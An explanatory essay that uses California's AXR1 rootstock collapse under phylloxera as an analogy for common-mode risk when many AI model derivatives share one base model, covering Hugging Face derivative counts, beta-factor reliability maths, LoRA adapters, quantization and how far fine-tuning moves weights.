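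Years of reliance on two rootstocks made replanting harder. Wolpert (1994), in *Use of phylloxera-resistant rootstocks in California 1994*, observed that this reliance had left the state's viticulturists with little experience to guide the choice of other ones. Europe had dozens of tested rootstocks, but few people in Napa knew how these rootstocks would perform on their land.

### A new strain or a weak root

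The failure has had two competing explanations ever since. One is that AXR1 was a sound rootstock until a new kind of phylloxera overcame it. The other is that AXR1 had never been properly resistant and failed in California for the same reason it had failed elsewhere.

The new-strain account came from the scientists who investigated the outbreak. UC Davis told the public that type A phylloxera had been in California for 100 years, that growers had coped with it by planting resistant rootstocks, and that type B then appeared and "outwitted" them. Granett and colleagues supported the distinction experimentally in 1985, showing that type B survived and bred better on AXR1 than type A did. The theory also explains why AXR1 looked healthy in so many years of Californian trials, which is hard to explain if the insects had not changed.

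Downie takes the opposing view, that AXR1 was "never a truly GP-resistant rootstock" (GP is grape phylloxera). In this account, some of the insects already in California, or others like them, could always feed on AXR1, and they multiplied once growers planted tens of thousands of acres of it in the 1970s. The failures in France, Sicily and South Africa strongly support this view. They happened on other continents, decades before anybody found type B, so AXR1's weakness can't have depended on one new Californian insect.

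Another argument against type B, from Wein.plus, is that vineyards on other rootstocks did not suffer. This proves little, since an insect specially adapted to AXR1 would also have left the other rootstocks alone.

Later research made the two accounts easier to reconcile. When Walker studied the genetics of Californian phylloxera, he found many strains beyond A and B, each able to feed on different roots. In *California grape phylloxera more variable than expected*, Granett, Walker and colleagues (1996) suggested that this variety came from either several separate introductions of the insect or new strains evolving on susceptible or weakly resistant roots.

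The second possibility is that AXR1's weak resistance produced the strain that destroyed it. A weakly resistant root lets some phylloxera survive. If one female is better at feeding on the main roots, nearly all her descendants will share the ability, because phylloxera mostly reproduce without mating. They soon outnumber the rest, and growers notice what looks like a new strain. UC IPM now gives this as its reason for avoiding rootstocks with European parentage, and cites type B on AXR1 as an example.

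The spread of drip irrigation may also have affected the timing. John Williams, who owns the Frog's Leap winery in Napa, blames it because it keeps a vine's roots near the surface, where phylloxera lives. He stopped irrigating an AXR1 vineyard that was already in poor condition, and says its vines lasted far longer than many of his neighbours' vines. This is one grower's experience without a controlled comparison, but it is compatible with either account.

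The evidence favours AXR1's weak resistance as the underlying cause of its failure, with the type B strain as the trigger. Bioletti warned against AXR1 in 1921 without knowing about type B, and growers who followed his advice would have avoided the loss. The university's first announcements described AXR1 as one of the resistant rootstocks, but a later one, UC Davis' *Soil Fungi Linked to Insect-Associated Decline of Resistant Rootstocks*, calls it "poorly resistant".

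Planting so much AXR1 determined how much California lost, but it didn't make the roots fail. Napa's growers also relied on St. George in the same years, and those vines survived. Twight reported that in 1902, 72 per cent of France's replanted vineyards stood on *V. riparia* roots, a greater concentration than AXR1 ever reached in California by most estimates. Phylloxera was in every French wine region by then and did not destroy those vineyards. If only a tenth of the vineyards in Napa and Sonoma had been on AXR1, it would still have failed, but the cost would have been perhaps a seventh as large.

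The two factors are partly linked, however. A large area of one weak rootstock supports more insects, which makes it more likely that one of them will be a female that can exploit that rootstock. Uniform planting may therefore have hastened the failure as well as enlarging it.

### The roots that held

Rootstocks of purely American parentage have an excellent record against phylloxera. Ollat and colleagues judge that the ability of American species and the rootstocks bred from them to control the insect "remains intact" after 150 years. PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank reports that resistance in rootstocks with no European parentage has lasted for over 120 years.

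The rootstock 3309 Couderc shows how durable a single variety can be. It is a cross between *V. riparia* and *V. rupestris* from the 1880s, and it scored 18 out of 20 in Twight's bulletin. French nurseries still grafted 18 million vines onto it in 2024. Since the 1880s, phylloxera has gone through several hundred generations, much of that time in contact with genetically identical roots, where a pest might be expected to adapt.

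Nobody has fully explained why phylloxera hasn't overcome this resistance. Ollat and colleagues suggest the reason is that several genes are involved. In 1966 Denis Boubals published a study of more than 8,000 hybrids from 57 crosses. He examined them for the large galls that phylloxera causes on woody roots and concluded that several genes control resistance in every resistant species. More recent work has located some of these genes on different chromosomes. An insect that evolved to overcome one gene would still have to overcome the others. Most rootstocks are also only a cross or two away from wild vines, so breeding has had little chance to break up the combination of genes that natural selection produced.

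AXR1 got half of its genes from a European vine, and that one cross was enough to weaken the combination of genes behind its resistance. In *Genetic control of phylloxera resistance*, Roush, Granett and Walker (2001) repeated the cross between AXR1's parents, Aramon and Ganzin. They bred the offspring with each other and with both parents, then infested the next generation with phylloxera to see which plants formed galls. Their early results suggested that more than one gene was responsible for resistance.

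Not every rootstock with a European parent is bound to fail, although Roush and colleagues wrote that such rootstocks "now fail" and UC IPM tells growers to avoid them. Three rootstocks with European ancestry, Fercal, 41 B and 333 EM, supplied 18 per cent of all French grafts in 2024, largely because they tolerate lime. ACENOLOGIA reports that another, O39-16, is half European and had resisted phylloxera in Californian vineyards for more than 30 years by 2017.

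Boubals's findings on dominance offer a likely explanation. Hybrids keep resistance from *V. berlandieri*, an ancestor of the three French rootstocks, better than resistance from *V. rupestris*, the American parent of AXR1. They also keep resistance well from the muscadine vine, the other parent of O39-16. European parentage is therefore a reason to test a rootstock more rigorously, but which American parent it has matters too.

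Resistant roots have also failed against other pests, for reasons other than European parentage. Growers chose the rootstocks Harmony and Freedom for their resistance to root-knot nematodes, but two strains of the worm can now feed on both. Their resistance also breaks down when the soil reaches 30°C, which is common near the surface in warm vineyards. Phylloxera's failure to adapt to the roots of a few vine species in 150 years doesn't guarantee that those roots will withstand every other threat in the soil.

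### Galls on the root tips

Phylloxera feeds on American roots, and in some places it appears to be getting better at it. *Phylloxera Populations on Resistant Rootstocks*, a 2012 note for growers by Cooper, the viticulture adviser for Napa County, reports nodosities (small galls on young root tips) on the rootstock 101-14 from one end of the Napa Valley to the other. Growers had widely planted 101-14, a purely American cross, to replace AXR1.

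In a few vineyards, the vines on 101-14 were stunted. Most of the badly affected blocks stood on heavy clay that cracks in summer, and Walker thought the cracking might be tearing the rootstock's shallow roots and adding to the effect of the insects. Cooper found no tuberosities, the vine-killing galls that form on older roots, and wrote that nobody had found them on any rootstock of purely American parentage.

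Granett and Walker had studied similar cases some years earlier. At four sites, vines on 101-14 and another American rootstock, Teleki 5C, were declining, and phylloxera was unusually common on their young feeder roots but absent from their mature ones. Soil fungi were more virulent where the vines were weak. They suspected that dead AXR1 roots, left in the soil from the previous vineyard, had sustained the fungi, and that phylloxera spread them to the new vines while probing the roots. They said the phylloxera might instead have become more virulent.

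Granett and Walker then tested the idea in a greenhouse experiment, reported in *Nodosity populations on rootstocks are not a current threat to Californian vineyards*. They looked for fungal infections spreading from nodosities to mature roots through the insects' probing, but the results did not support their suspicion. They also surveyed rootstocks in three counties and found many populations of phylloxera on the root tips but no vine damage that they could link to the insects. They concluded that something else about the original sites had caused the decline.

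The insects' ability to thrive on root tips was a genetic trait, not an effect of the site, so natural selection could act on it. However, colonies from three different rootstocks in the same vineyard showed no sign of specialising in the root they came from. Such specialisation would be expected if each rootstock were breeding its own strain.

Walker told GuildSomm that he had isolated phylloxera strains able to feed on the root tips of almost all rootstocks, including many that people consider highly resistant. He did not know whether phylloxera had always had this ability or had evolved it in vineyards. In *Sources of Resistance to Root-knot Nematode and Phylloxera*, he also warned that the narrow genetic base of rootstocks may make new virulent strains more likely.

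Reports from other countries describe similar findings. Ollat and colleagues describe an Australian strain, G19, that produced many nodosities and adult insects on young potted cuttings of Teleki 5C. PlantwisePlus lists distinct strains in Italy. It also lists a joint German and New Zealand project in which the susceptibility of the same rootstocks differed between phylloxera from the two countries.

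Specialists largely agree on these observations but disagree about what they mean for the future. Some consider the root-tip galls harmless because a vine replaces its root tips quickly, and feeding there has rarely led to decline in 150 years. Others see the galls as a possible first stage. Large populations on the root tips give the insect more opportunities to produce a strain that can attack the main roots, particularly since it occasionally reproduces sexually and mixes its genes. Experiments on potted cuttings can't settle the question because an eight-week-old plant has no old woody roots to attack.

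The evidence so far supports vigilance more than alarm. Root-tip feeding is common, but nobody has yet observed phylloxera move from the root tips to the main roots of an American rootstock. If it did so on SO4, it could attack the roots of almost a quarter of the vines that French nurseries grafted in 2024, and growers would need to find out quickly whether SO4's close relatives were also vulnerable.

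## How many models share a base, and what that does to the risk

AI developers rely on one family of base models more heavily than French nurseries rely on any one rootstock. In 2024, French nurseries grafted 24 per cent of their vines onto the rootstock SO4. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in February 2026, 69 per cent of new derivatives of the leading open language models came from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anybody can download the weights of an open model. One flaw would not necessarily disable all the Qwen derivatives, because the name Qwen covers many different sets of weights and a derivative may lose a flaw that its base had.

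### A succession of leaders

The leading family has changed twice in about two years. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta, which publishes the Llama models, peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, though the latter figure may be partly a temporary peak, because Alibaba released a new generation, Qwen3.5, that month. For May 2025 to March 2026, Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40 per cent or more and slowly growing, with Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10 per cent each.

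Developers have practical reasons to choose Qwen. Alibaba publishes it in sizes from under a billion weights to several hundred billion, so most developers can find one that fits their hardware. Permissive licences also help. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily story about Hugging Face's figures, reports that 81 per cent of the larger Chinese models use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which let companies modify a model and sell the result.

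Rootstocks change much more slowly than base models. The five leading ones have occupied about two-thirds of France's mother-vine area since 2003. Fast turnover among base models limits the damage from a flawed base, which gains few new derivatives once developers move on. But it leaves less time to find the flaw. AXR1 had failed in Europe decades before most Californian growers planted it, whereas a new base model has no track record. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The derivatives developers make in those weeks may stay in use much longer.

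### What the counts include

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in its August 2026 report, as quoted by the technology analysis firm Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the total for Meta's models, and Qwen's total was growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. It had passed 170,000 by the next report, at the end of November, according to the Chinese news story *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网, 2026).

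Other totals for the same family differ widely. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. In August Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), but that figure appears to cover other download sites as well.

Lambert and Brand calculated their shares from a much narrower count. They tracked about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT, and counted a derivative only if its uploader had named one of these as the base and it had more than five downloads. These rules exclude many abandoned experiments and most spam, although some spam still distorted the figures for June 2024. They also exclude image generators, which have large families of their own, and any model whose uploader named a lesser-known derivative as its base.

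Lambert and Brand also excluded copies that merely repackage a model to run on a personal computer. This makes sense for measuring which models developers prefer to build on, because small, popular models attract many such copies. But anyone assessing common-mode risk would want to include them, because a flaw is likely to survive in a repackaged copy of the same weights.

### Repositories and real use

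These counts treat every repository, the online folder that holds a model, as equally important, but most are hardly used. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, citing Hugging Face's August report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, says that 85.6 per cent of public models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times and that 1.5 per cent account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. A flaw in one popular derivative could therefore affect far more people than a flaw in 10,000 obscure ones.

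Downloads are an imperfect measure of use as well. Automated software tests fetch small models over and over, whereas a company may download a model once and serve it to all its customers. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many providers, has records that give a very different ranking. In January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled 31 per cent of the text that went through OpenRouter's leading open models, and one from the electronics company Xiaomi handled 27 per cent. Meta's share had dropped from 37 per cent to zero between January and August 2025, although developers were still basing about a tenth of new derivatives on Llama. (OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so zero means that no Llama model made the list.)

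These figures exclude closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, and other businesses build products on those models by sending requests over the internet. Many of these products rely on the same unmodified model, but they don't appear among Hugging Face's derivatives. The share of all AI products that depend on any single base could therefore be well above or below what the open-model figures suggest.

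Buyers can't easily judge their exposure from the publisher's name either. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tunes, conversions or other adaptations of Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carries DeepSeek's name, but DeepSeek made it by training Qwen's weights further on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model. People had downloaded it 24.7 million times by May 2026. A business that bought models from three suppliers to spread its risk might therefore get three models built on the same base.

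### One family, many roots

Qwen is more like a group of related rootstocks than a single one. In a 2026 tally of Hugging Face's records, 271 separate Qwen base models had 134,553 derivatives, an average of about 500 each. Some of the 271 are adapted from others, but models of different sizes have different weights, so a flaw in one need not exist in the rest. They may still share training data that gives them similar flaws, much as sibling rootstocks can inherit the same weakness from a parent.

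The same tally includes 38,823 derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. They come from only 17 base models, an average of nearly 2,300 each. Qwen has the larger family, but the average Black Forest Labs base has over four times as many derivatives as the average Qwen base.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, linking each derivative to the base its uploader declared. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite language model contains 147 models over five generations. The Granite model has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep. The model with the most direct children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from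 Black Forest Labs.

In the same data, Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. On those totals, the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings, but two fine-tunes picked at random have only about a 0.7 per cent chance of sharing a parent.

Two models are much more likely to share a family. If 69 per cent of new derivatives come from Qwen and 11 per cent from Meta, two picked at random will both come from Qwen or both from Meta about 49 per cent of the time (0.69² + 0.11² = 0.49). The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Laufer and colleagues included models of every kind, not just language models, and the 0.7 per cent covers only direct parents, so it misses fine-tunes that share a more distant ancestor. But the gap is so wide that the number of models a flaw affects would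 depend heavily on where it began. A flaw peculiar to one set of weights would affect far fewer models than Qwen's overall share suggests, while a flaw in data that Alibaba used for the whole family could affect many more.

An intermediate copy of a base model can also be a common point of failure. According to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models. A mistake in one of Unsloth's files could affect every model built on that file, but not models built directly on the original. Similarly, an infected field of mother vines harms one nursery's customers.

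Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are, using each model's metadata, such as its licence, language and task, and its model card, the page that documents it. They did not compare the models' weights. They found that siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent. If uploaders changed these details at random, each child would tend to be closer to its parent than to its siblings. Developers apparently make the same kinds of change, such as listing fewer languages and favouring English. This is weak evidence about shared flaws, since two models with identical descriptions can behave differently.

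A warning about a base model could easily disappear before it reaches the people who use a derivative. On average, a derivative's model card is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". Some uploaders don't declare a base at all, so the trees are incomplete, as are France's records of rootstocks in existing vineyards.

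### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have had to calculate the effect of shared causes since the 1970s. A reactor may have several emergency pumps so that it can survive the loss of one, but the spares are little help if they all have the same defect. The beta-factor model is one of the simplest ways to allow for this. It divides the probability that a unit fails, Q, into an independent part and a shared part:

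Q = Q(independent) + Q(shared)

β = Q(shared) / Q

Beta (β) is the fraction of each unit's failure probability that comes from a shared cause. Suppose a pump fails 1 per cent of the time when operators need it. If two such pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 occasions. If β is 0.1, each pump has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a shared cause disables both. They then fail together about once in 925 occasions, nearly 11 times as often, although each pump is as reliable as before.

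A third pump would reduce the chance of total failure a hundredfold if the pumps failed independently. Because it has the same defect as the first two, it reduces the chance by only about 7 per cent. Adding a backup model built on the same base may bring similarly little benefit.

### A hundred derivatives

Suppose 100 organisations each use a different derivative, and each derivative has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. These figures are invented. If the failures are independent, an average of five derivatives fail each year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the yearly total varies, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.2. In about 98 years out of 100, between one and ten derivatives fail.

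Now suppose that all 100 share a base with a hidden flaw. Each year has a 1 per cent chance that something triggers the flaw and every derivative fails. In other years, each derivative has a 4 per cent chance of failing for its own reasons. The average number of failures per year is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 4, or 4.96, almost the same as before. In the beta-factor model, β is about 0.2.

The standard deviation is now 9.7, the square root of a variance of about 95. Ordinary failures contribute 0.99 × 100 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 3.8, to that variance. The difference between a year with 100 failures and a year with about four contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × (100 − 4)², or about 91.2. An event that happens on average once a century therefore accounts for 96 per cent of the variance.

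If only 30 of the derivatives inherit the flaw, about 33 fail in a bad year, when something triggers the flaw, because the other 70 can still fail for their own reasons. The average number of failures per year falls to 4.3, since most of the derivatives don't have the flaw, and the standard deviation falls to 3.5.

The table also includes a case in which the 100 derivatives are split equally among five bases. Each base has its own flaw, which all its derivatives inherit. Each flaw has a 1 per cent chance of being triggered, independently of the others.

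| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Failures when one shared flaw strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 5.0 | 2.2 | No shared flaw |
| One base, all inherit the flaw | 5.0 | 9.7 | 100 |
| One base, 30% inherit the flaw | 4.3 | 3.5 | About 33 |
| Five bases, all inherit their base's flaw | 5.0 | 4.7 | About 23 |

Using five bases instead of one doesn't reduce the average number of failures, and it makes shared failures more frequent. A shared failure happens in about one year in 20 with five bases, compared with one year in 100 with a single base, but it disables about 20 derivatives instead of 100. Five bases are better if losing 100 derivatives at once is more than five times as bad as losing 20. This is likely when organisations rely on each other for backup, as when one hospital takes another's patients.

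The danger doesn't show in the average, and ordinary experience can be misleading too. In 99 years out of 100, the derivatives on a single flawed base have about four failures, against five for the independent ones. There is an 82 per cent chance that the flaw will not strike in 20 years, and anyone comparing the records then would probably conclude that the shared base was safer. The Californian trials of AXR1 were misleading for much the same reason.

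A larger population does little to reduce the risk from a shared flaw. With 10,000 independent derivatives, the standard deviation falls from 2.2 to 0.2 per cent of the population, because random failures largely average out. If all 10,000 inherit one flaw, it falls only from 9.7 to 9.6 per cent. The variety among tens of thousands of Qwen derivatives would therefore give a developer no protection against a flaw they all inherited.

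### Why the inheritance rate matters

The basic beta-factor model assumes that the shared cause disables every unit. This suits identical pumps better than derivatives, which people have altered in different ways. Engineers also use a variant, the binomial failure rate model, which gives each unit some chance of surviving the shared cause. For derivatives, that chance depends largely on the inheritance rate.

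The part of the standard deviation that comes from the shared flaw is:

N × h × (1 − b) × √(s × (1 − s))

Here N is the number of derivatives, h is the inheritance rate, b is each derivative's background chance of failure and s is the chance that something triggers the flaw. Halving the inheritance rate therefore halves this part of the spread. In the example, an inheritance rate of 10 per cent would bring the overall standard deviation back to 2.2, the same as for independent failures. A bad year would still happen about once a century, but with around 14 failures instead of 100.

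The other important unknown, s, is much harder to estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can draw on records of component failures from many reactors, but base models are too new to have a comparable history, and developers replace them too quickly for one to accumulate. A flaw that occurs once in a hundred years may never appear in the records.

Researchers can measure the inheritance rate without waiting for a disaster. They need a known flaw in a base model, a test that reliably detects it and a random sample of the model's derivatives. If 30 of 100 derivatives fail the test, the true rate is probably between about 21 and 39 per cent. That range is precise enough to distinguish a flaw most derivatives have lost from one nearly all of them keep.

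The result applies only to the flaw that the researchers tested. Fine-tuning might correct a false belief about medicine in most derivatives and leave a security weakness in nearly all of them, so each flaw has its own inheritance rate. The share of derivatives that keep a flaw may also differ from the share of users exposed to it. A careful study would report both, because if 30 per cent of derivatives keep a flaw but one of those serves 90 per cent of the users, most users are exposed.

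Researchers also need to sample different branches of the family tree. If one popular fine-tune removes a flaw, all the models built on it may be free of that flaw, and testing 50 of them would be closer to testing one model 50 times than to testing 50 independent ones. The sample needs to include different kinds of derivative as well. In the 2026 tally, 70 per cent of Qwen derivatives were adapters, so a study of full fine-tunes alone could give the wrong rate for most of the family.

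## What fine-tuning changes in the base, and what a graft leaves alone

Most Qwen derivatives leave the base's weights unchanged, and even full fine-tuning often reuses the base's internal mechanisms. Derivatives of one model therefore tend to have much in common, which supports the comparison with grafted vines. But fine-tuning can also destroy a protection that the base had, and growers have not seen a scion do that to a root.

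### What crosses the join

The genetic messages that cross the join of a grafted vine include small RNAs, which can silence genes in the cells they reach.

Rubio, Stammitti and colleagues (2022), in *Small RNA populations reflect the complex dialogue established between heterograft partners*, traced these messages in young Cabernet Sauvignon vines grafted on Gloire de Montpellier, a parent of many commercial rootstocks. They collected small RNAs from the roots, set aside those that matched the rootstock's genome, and searched the rest for exact matches to Cabernet Sauvignon. Then they did the reverse with RNA from the shoot tips. They found messages from 2,725 regions of the scion's genome in the roots, and from 228 regions of the rootstock's genome in the shoot tips. The true numbers are probably higher, because the method can't trace a message whose sequence is the same in both plants.

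Rubio and colleagues also tested ten places in the scion's DNA that signals from the root might affect. Three of them carried more methylation than the same places in Cabernet Sauvignon grafted onto its own kind. Methylation is a chemical tag that can switch a gene off without altering its sequence, so a rootstock seems able to change how a scion uses some of its genes.

These effects can help or harm a grower. Zhao, Zhong and Song (2020), in *Transfer of endogenous small RNAs between branches of scions and rootstocks*, describe ordinary sweet cherry scions that gained resistance to a virus from small RNAs made by a genetically engineered rootstock. Ollat and colleagues report that Négrette, a French grape variety, became highly prone to grey rot when grafted, probably because the rootstock made it grow too vigorously. But they conclude that rootstocks do not alter the general character of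 European varieties.

The DNA that cells exchange at the graft join can include a whole genome. *Mechanisms Underlying Graft Union Formation and Rootstock Scion Interaction in Horticultural Plants* cites a case in which this produced fertile new plants with the chromosomes of both partners. Such exchanges do not change the roots below.

For phylloxera, the important question is whether a scion can weaken the root's resistance. This is possible in principle, because many messages travel down to the roots, but Rubio and colleagues did not test it. It is reassuring that many European varieties have grown on the same few American rootstocks for about 150 years. If some scions made their roots vulnerable, growers would probably have noticed those varieties dying on roots that supported others.

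### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning starts from the base's weights and can change all of them. Each derivative is therefore a complete new set of weights, as large as the base. A copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so 100 fully fine-tuned versions would need 35 terabytes.

An adapter avoids this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the commonest kind, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes an original matrix, W0, and adds the product of two much thinner ones, B and A:

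W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. The developer chooses a number called the rank, say 16. B then has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the weights in B and A, which total 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8 per cent of the number in W0.

The model passes the same input through both W0 and BA and adds the results. B starts at zero, so the derivative model is identical to the base until training begins. After training, the developer can add BA to W0 to make a single matrix, and can later subtract BA to recover the base.

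Hu and colleagues used adapters of rank 4 on two matrices in each layer, which cut the file for a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One copy of the base and 100 adapters would then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. But all 100 products may then run on one physical copy of the base. If somebody corrupts that file, they can all fail together, even if the base model had no flaw when its developer released it.

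An adapter is the closest thing in AI to a scion, because it adds something new to a base that stays the same. The base still computes its own output, but the model adds the adapter's output to it before passing the result on, so the adapter can counteract the base. A flaw in the base weights, W0, is still in the file after this training, but the adapter may have cancelled its effect.

### Why a few weights can change so much

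In an adapter of rank 1, for example, A is a single row of 4,096 numbers that measures how strongly one pattern is present in the input. B is a single column of 4,096 numbers that pushes the output in one direction in proportion to that measurement. These 8,192 numbers can alter all 16.8 million entries of the combined matrix, and they affect every input that contains the pattern.

Hu and colleagues found that adapters of very low rank were often sufficient. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, GPT-3 with a rank-1 adapter on two matrices per layer scored 73.4 per cent, against 73.8 per cent for full fine-tuning. They did not expect this to hold for every task. A model adapted to a language missing from its pretraining, for example, might need far more extensive changes.

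Small updates may be enough because the base already has most of what the task requires. Hu and colleagues compared a trained update with the original matrix in one layer of GPT-3. The update had a size of 6.91, while the original matrix had a size of 0.32 along the same directions, well above the 0.02 along random directions. The adapter had apparently taken weak features in the base and amplified them about 21 times.

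A small change can then grow as a language model writes, because the model produces text one piece at a time and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the base gives "yes" a 51 per cent chance and "no" a 49 per cent chance as the first word of an answer. If fine-tuning shifts two percentage points from "yes" to "no", then "no" becomes more likely, and the rest of the answer will usually follow from the first word.

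### Compression and merging

A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but quantization to 4 bits cuts this to 4 gigabytes. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one, usually after rescaling small groups of weights to limit the error. This changes nearly every weight slightly but doesn't train the model to do anything new. A quantized model is a slightly imperfect copy of the original, so it is more like a cutting from the same plant than a graft.

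The simplest way to merge models is to average their weights. If two models come from the same base, W0, and their training changed it by D1 and D2, the average is:

W = W0 + (D1 + D2) / 2

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base keeps the base weights in full but only half of each model's changes to them. If only one model had corrected a flaw in the base, the merged model would contain half of that correction. That may or may not be enough to fix the flaw, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. Vines have no real equivalent, since a cross passes on whole genes rather than averaging them.

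### Which kinds developers make

Adapters are the most common kind of derivative in the Qwen family, but the mix is quite different in other families. The table shows the three main kinds of derivative for five of the largest organisations in the 2026 tally of Hugging Face's records.

| Developer of the base | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 94,320 (70%) | 28,908 (21%) | 9,564 (7%) |
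| Google | 38,865 (52%) | 32,433 (43%) | 3,187 (4%) |
| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 (97%) | 812 (2%) | 211 (1%) |
| Meta | 13,225 (34%) | 21,056 (54%) | 3,597 (9%) |
| OpenAI | 3,592 (22%) | 12,304 (74%) | 672 (4%) |

Across the 20 organisations in the tally, adapters made up 53 per cent of derivatives and fine-tunes 39 per cent. An adapter attaches to a base much as a scion does, leaving the base's weights unchanged. The adapter share may be higher, because a developer can fold an adapter into the base and upload the result as an ordinary fine-tune. The tally lists no merges, although Hugging Face has a separate category for them, so it probably missed them or counted them under another heading.

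These are shares of uploads, and most uploads have few users. A company with a popular product may be able to afford full fine-tuning, while a hobbyist can make dozens of adapters on one graphics card. The share of people who use a model with an unchanged base could therefore be much lower than 53 per cent.

### How far full fine-tuning moves the weights

Developers use several kinds of training after pretraining, and these change the weights by very different amounts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Preference training makes the better of two answers more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good results, such as solving a problem correctly.

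Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared successive versions of several open models, including Olmo-3, which its developers published at many stages. Shiromani measured each change as a fraction of the overall size of the weights. The supervised stages changed the weights by about 15 per cent, while most preference and reinforcement stages changed them by roughly 0.1 per cent. The stretches of pretraining that Shiromani examined changed them by about 37 per cent.

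The smallest changes had the most effect for their size. Shiromani calculated how far each change shifted the model's next-word probabilities, then divided this by the effect of a random change of the same size. The ratio was about 1 for pretraining, 5 for supervised fine-tuning, 400 to 1,500 for reinforcement learning and 400 to 23,000 for preference training. Because the effect of a small change grows with the square of its size, a random change would have to be about 38 times as large to match a preference stage with a ratio of 1,450 (√1,450 ≈ 38).

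Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning (in which they included preference training) left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. This seems to suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most of the base alone, as a graft does.

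Rounding may explain much of this lack of change, however. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so a training step that is too small is lost when the software rounds the result. Shiromani found that rounding froze 36 to 99 per cent of the weights in a small Qwen model, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. At a learning rate of 0.000005, no weight larger than about 0.0026 changed.

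Shiromani also repeated the preference stage of another open model, OLMo-2, while storing the weights at 32 bits. Shiromani then rounded them to 16 bits, and about 48 per cent exactly matched their values before training, as in the published model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a similar contrast, with at most about 0.001 per cent of the main weights unchanged in its 32-bit fine-tunes of small models.

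The result also depends on what counts as a change. *TopoTuner* (2026) gives figures for three models after full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and counts a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.000001. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, uses a much higher threshold, 1 per cent of the typical spread of the weights in the same matrix. No weight moved that far, even after full fine-tuning.

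| Source | Training | Smallest movement that counts | Weights that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Reinforcement and preference | 0.00001 | 4% to 31.5% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Supervised | 0.00001 | 85% to 94% |
| *TopoTuner* | Full fine-tuning, three models | 0.000001 | 15% to 31% |
| *Rank Measures* | Fine-tuning of small models at 32 bits | Any movement | Over 99.9% |
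| *What Broke & Why* | Reinforcement, full fine-tuning | 1% of the typical spread | 0% |

Full fine-tuning changes almost everything or almost nothing in the base, depending on the measure. *What Broke & Why* found that it moved the weights about seven times as far as LoRA, an adapter method, but the two runs used models of different sizes, so the gap may not come from the method alone. Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning depends less on how many weights moved than on whether the parts of the model that produce the flaw still work the same way.

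### Old circuits, new behaviour

Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a circuit, a small set of the model's components that together produce it. These components are often attention heads, which bring information from earlier parts of the text into the current calculation. Researchers can compare a circuit before and after fine-tuning to tell whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or adjusted one the base already had.

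Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, did this for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model a false statement, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and checked whether it answered from the statement or from what it had learned in pretraining. They compared each base model with a version its developer had trained to follow instructions.

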